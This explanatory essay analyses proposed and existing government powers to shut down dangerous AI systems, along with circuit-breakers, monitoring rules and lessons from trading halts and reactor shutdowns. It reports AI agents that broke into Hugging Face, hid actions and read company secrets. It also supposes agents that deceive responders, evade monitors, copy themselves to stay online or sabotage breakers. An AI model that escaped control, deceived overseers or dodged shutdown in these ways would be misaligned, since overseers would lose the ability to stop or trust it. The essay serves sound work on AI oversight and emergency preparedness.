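A government can act more freely at home than abroad, because its legislature can create a power to shut down an AI system before an emergency. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament proposed such powers in 2026, but neither country has adopted one. With such a power in place, officials would not have to spend time looking for legal authority. They would still have to decide what to switch off and find out what else would stop as a result, but they can do much of that work in advance.

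### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down its system. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

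The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. The cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Unintended behaviour counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Other triggers, which require no harm, include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing safety restrictions without permission. Officials could therefore act early, but the wording is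 broad enough to cover an agent that raises its own spending limit to finish a routine purchase. The main restraint is that the measures must be proportionate to the incident.

The secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need a judge's approval. The order could require the company to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, cut off all users, or shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that uses the system, for example, would usually be much better off with an older model than with none.

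A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify. It could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million for breaking the bill's other rules. A company that earns $30 billion a year from AI takes in about $82 million a day, so the largest developers could afford the fine for a while. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would be harder to ignore.

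The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before a reply was due. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and gives customers no right of appeal.

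*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to two recent incidents, but the bill's text fits neither of them well. In one, the Hugging Face break-in, most of the activity came from an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The bill also exempts incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, but it would have to do so during an emergency.

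The other incident is the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Such a workaround creates a risk of misuse by people, and it would probably not count as a covered incident unless the model also behaved in a way its developer did not intend.

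The bill would also do little about the agent that Colgan and colleagues imagined in a shared data centre. The mid-sized firm running the agent probably earns too little to be covered. The developer may be covered but cannot reach this copy of the agent, and the bill would not let the secretary give orders to the building's operator. The bill would strengthen the steps of their ladder that depend on the developer, but it would not close the gaps in electricity and communications law.

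Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the incident until eight days after Hugging Face had removed the intruder, so it could have met that deadline and still told the government too late for it to help. The shutdown power would be much more useful if companies had to send a preliminary report within an hour or two, even if only to say that something was wrong.

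By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

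Blocking a model before release harms fewer bystanders than shutting it down later, because nobody depends on it yet. But agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the main model involved, so a check at release would have come too late. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warning signs in May and June if OpenAI's staff had told them about the message board.

### Britain's last-resort power

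Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

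Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling the House of Commons that the power would cover both AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The amendment is narrower, because it applies only if a network has already been compromised. It would not cover a company that was training a dangerous system without any security failure.

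The amendment's most useful parts concern preparation. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. They could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials entered and closed the premises themselves, the text would let the operator, but not its tenants, ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

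Sobel had support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net".

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would give little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

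This is a good objection to relying on the power for protection against foreign AI systems, but a weak one to having the power at all, because a British order could still reach an agent running in a British data centre. Other countries have chemical plants too, but the government does not treat that as a reason to leave a dangerous one open in Britain. A better objection would have been that closing a data centre could itself cause the large-scale disruption the amendment is meant to prevent.

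Ministers have instead chosen to seek more information. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to help them learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that a new government clause would give officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Better information would make any later shutdown more accurate, but officials would still need a way to carry it out.

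### Powers in Europe and China

The European Commission already has a related power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern that the model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

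Lawmakers designed Article 93 to supervise a market, and it would be slow in an emergency. Withdrawing a model from sale stops new customers from getting it, but does not necessarily stop an agent already running on somebody else's servers. Like the American bill, Article 93 is poorly suited to a model that its developer has not released.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment | Article 93 |
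|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed | Opposed by the government | In force |
| Who receives the order | Large AI companies | Data centres | Providers of general-purpose models |
| What permits it | A listed incident, some kinds without harm | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | A breach of the provider's duties, or a serious risk |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | A minister | European Commission |
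| Compensation | None provided | Possible after forced entry or closure | None provided |

In February 2025, China added AI security to the risks that authorities must monitor under its national emergency plan, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan assigns responsibilities for emergencies in general and contains little about AI specifically. Officials who discover a runaway system would have an existing chain of command to report to, but the plan doesn't specify which machines to disconnect.

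### Automatic breakers and verified escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different plans for accidents and for AI systems that actively resist control. In an accident, many agents might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, even though no agent is trying to escape. An automatic circuit-breaker would separate the agents, and engineers would investigate before restoring the service. Against a system that resists, officials would escalate in steps, each approved by more senior people than the last. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because the system might deceive them about this.

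The framework groups its steps into three classes: disrupting at most one data centre, shutting down networks or whole cloud regions, and widespread shutdowns of infrastructure such as power. Automatic triggers suit the lower classes much better, since a false alarm that cut off a country's electricity would be a catastrophe in itself. (The classes are designed for global emergencies. The hospital in the shared data centre would not regard the closure of its building as the mildest option.)

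One problem with this division is that responders may not know which kind of incident they have. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated and hid some of their actions, but nobody had told them to attack the company, and their motives were still disputed after weeks of study. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart. In some cases, the speed of an incident also matters more than the intention behind it. A hostile worm that doubles every ten seconds needs an automatic response even if verification would be useful, while people can discuss a gradual accident for months.

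It would therefore be better to decide in advance which measures can be automatic, by comparing the harm of a false trigger with the harm of a delay. If only one alarm in 50 is real, responding to the real one has to avert more than 50 times the cost of a single trigger. Pausing one agent might waste $10,000 of computing, so it would need to avert more than $500,000 of harm. If closing a shared data centre costs $20 million, it would need to avert more than $1 billion. Pausing an agent can reasonably be automatic, but a person should approve closing a data centre.

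Gruetzemacher also suggests that officials should escalate when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would do. This helps prevent excessive force, but officials would act too late if they counted only past damage. In the earlier example, where force did 40 units of harm, a threat that doubled every six hours took about 32 hours to do that much and would do another 40 units in the next six. Officials should compare the harm force would do with the harm it can still prevent.

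### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made pausing the default when responders are unsure about an alert. An AI monitor reads agents' reasoning and notifies staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The new rule's important feature is that uncertainty leads to a pause by default. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access, agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems. OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after an alert to start stopping its tests, and the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets in the meantime. Under the new rule, uncertainty would have led to a pause about five hours earlier. The half-hour deadline is short enough for a threat that doubles every six hours, which would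 grow by only 6% in that time. A threat that doubled hourly would grow by 41%, and the Slammer worm would have finished spreading 20 minutes before the deadline.

But the rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue. They knew where the activity came from and wrongly concluded that it was safe. Responders could make the same mistake within 30 minutes. Before calling an alert a false alarm, they should have to explain why the particular action was harmless, and preferably get a second person to agree.

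A quick response to alerts also depends on the monitor detecting the attack. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight in all ten runs. The test accompanied an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used attacks designed to be difficult, so real performance may be better.

OpenAI can apply a strict rule because it mostly pauses its own experiments. A cloud company that paused every doubtful customer after half an hour would interrupt many legitimate businesses. The company could set a similar deadline for milder measures, such as blocking an agent's new outgoing connections, and require more evidence before stopping the server. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, already sells a tool that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account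 by blocking the credentials involved.

### What trading halts achieve

American stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall does so again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

Even a very short pause can be effective. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push American share prices down by several percent within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover, although a single episode can't prove that they would have kept falling without the pause. The crash resembles the accident Gruetzemacher describes, in which programs react to each other too fast for people to intervene.

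Halts are much less effective when there is a lasting reason to sell. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% rule stopped American trading on four days, and the index still closed between 5% and 12% lower on each. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped. The halts gave people time to think but could not stop the pandemic, just as a pause will not remove a worm from infected machines.

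China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016, fared far worse. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first pause, before a further fall closed the market.

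An AI agent trying to stay online could copy itself as soon as it neared a known limit, or stay just below it. Governments should publish who can order a shutdown and on what general grounds, so that people can challenge abuses. But governments can keep the exact settings of an automatic detector secret and change them from time to time.

### What reactor shutdowns achieve

A nuclear reactor's protection system drops or drives control rods into the core when measurements such as pressure or power leave their safe range. This stops the chain reaction within seconds, without waiting for an operator to work out the cause. A false trigger is expensive but tolerable. With electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $2 million in sales if it stays off for two days. The average American reactor used to have several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year and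 now has fewer than one, so operators have reduced false triggers without giving up automatic protection.

One method is to require agreement between sensors, which can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Many reactors have four separate channels and shut down if any two report danger. If each channel independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real danger, the system will raise a false alarm only about 0.06% of the time and miss a real danger about 0.4% of the time.

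AI monitors could vote too, but four copies of the same model reading the same falsified log would probably all make the same mistake. A better system would combine an AI monitor with network records from the carrier, electricity readings and a log that the agent cannot edit.

Reactor shutdowns also show why stopping a system may not make it safe. When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. Their fuel kept producing heat, as it always does after a shutdown. A tsunami then disabled the backup power for cooling, and all three cores melted. If an agent controls water treatment or a chemical process, its operators need a plan for what will run the plant after the agent stops.

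Automatic systems can cause a larger problem when many respond at once. In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia each switched to backup power to protect their own equipment, and together they suddenly removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. If thousands of companies bought the same AI monitor and a faulty update made it falsely detect attacks at all of them, it could stop all their systems within minutes. Regulators could require updates to these monitors to go out in stages, as CrowdStrike's now do.

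### Preparing a response that is both fast and limited

Responders act bluntly when they lack the information or equipment to act precisely. Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not check users' nationality, and the agents in Virginia apparently could not tell one server from a whole enclosure of servers. Preparation can fix many of these problems. A data centre could keep an up-to-date list of which racks serve which tenants, mark the tenants whose outage would endanger lives, and install switches that disconnect a single rack.

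Somani and colleagues' 2025 report for RAND recommends that governments and developers agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign, who must be told and how they would contain the system. Agreed thresholds would have saved time in RAND's European exercises, where officials debated whether they were in a national crisis. The thresholds should be quick to observe. It is much easier to establish that an agent has created credentials no employee authorised than that humans have lost control.

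Each threshold can then trigger the least harmful measure that would slow the threat. Unauthorised credentials might justify suspending the agent's accounts for an hour. Evidence that it had entered a hospital or utility could justify cutting the network link to its racks. Officials would disconnect the whole building only if they could not find the racks or the agent was still active after they cut the link. Each measure should expire unless renewed, so that officials who want an extension have to explain what they have learned since it began.

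Manual backups make all of these measures less harmful. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three distribution companies. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the older equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. A hospital can similarly keep a recent copy of its records on a computer that works without a network.

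Such backups also make force easier to justify. If they cut the harm of closing the data centre in the earlier example from 40 units to 20, the probability needed to justify acting without a 24-hour investigation would fall from 73% to 57%. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to take drastic action if society can survive it. That helps in a real emergency, but it also makes needless shutdowns more tempting. Backups are worth the money in either case, because power cuts and ransomware are common.

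Drills reveal problems that are hard to see in a written plan. Before its outage in October 2021, Facebook's engineers had practised recovering from the loss of whole data centres. They later said this had helped them restore services without overloading the power supply. But they had never simulated the loss of the network connecting all the data centres, which was what failed in the outage. A drill for a rogue AI should include the failure of the responders' own email, phones and cloud accounts.

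Teams also need to practise cancelling an order. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared one. A mistaken shutdown would be harder to reverse than a mistaken alert, because engineers have to restart systems in the right order.

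Many threats will cross borders, and foreign governments need a way to ask for help before they consider acting alone. Computer emergency teams already exchange technical warnings, and could agree on a standard request that lists the addresses involved, the evidence and the action needed. Political leaders need a separate channel to explain a sudden disconnection that might look like an attack. Smith and colleagues also recommend setting up such communications in advance, after the players in their exercise wanted China's help against a rogue AI.

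A communication channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Regular contact between engineers may survive a political dispute better than a hotline between ministers. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Governments could act on that principle more easily if they also agreed whom to contact.

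### Abuse and hijacking

A government could use its power to shut down dangerous AI systems against one that merely embarrasses it. Governments already block the internet to suppress protests, usually in the name of public order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official could cite a trivial case of concealment or a changed setting to order a company to switch off a chatbot a few days before an election. The order would have to be proportionate, but a court might not rule until after the vote. The bill would also exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might not see the evidence.

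Supporters of an emergency shutdown power usually argue that companies could abuse its absence as badly as officials could abuse the power, by keeping a dangerous but profitable system running. That is a reason to have the power, but not to give it to one person. Congress could make an order lapse unless a judge confirms it within 48 hours. An independent commission like Japan's could approve categories of measures beforehand. Customers who depend on the system should also be able to challenge an order, because a company that wants good relations with the government may not appeal.

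An emergency shutdown switch is also a target for attackers. American law requires telephone companies to build in a way for investigators to carry out authorised wiretaps. In 2024, US officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several of these companies and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. In Greece, unknown intruders used similar equipment in 2004 and 2005 to listen to the phones of the prime minister and other officials. A system that let a minister shut down any data centre remotely would be at least as attractive to an enemy, who could use it to disable hospitals and payment networks without writing any malware.

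The risk grows with the number of machines one command can reach. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence, according to Axios. This could cut off a rogue system's computing power even if nobody knew where the chips were. But anyone who took over the licensing system could stop legitimate computers worldwide. Separate regional licensing bodies would limit the damage but make it harder to act against a system that had spread across regions.

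For a single data centre, the safest shutdown order is one that people carry out on site. Officials from two separate bodies would sign it, and the operator would confirm it by calling them back on numbers already on file. Staff would then disconnect the racks listed in the order by hand. If these checks took ten minutes, a threat that doubled every six hours would grow by about 2%. Neither a hacker with one official's stolen password nor an agent imitating that official's voice could shut down the data centre.

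Automatic breakers can't have these checks, and their designers must decide what should happen if the breaker itself fails. Gruetzemacher wants a failed breaker to disconnect the system, so that an AI cannot stay online by sabotaging the breaker. But an attacker could then cause an outage by damaging it. Disconnection is the right default for an experimental agent in a laboratory. For a system that helps run a hospital or a power grid, a failed breaker should hand control to staff or to a simpler backup, and the operator should not connect the AI until that backup works.
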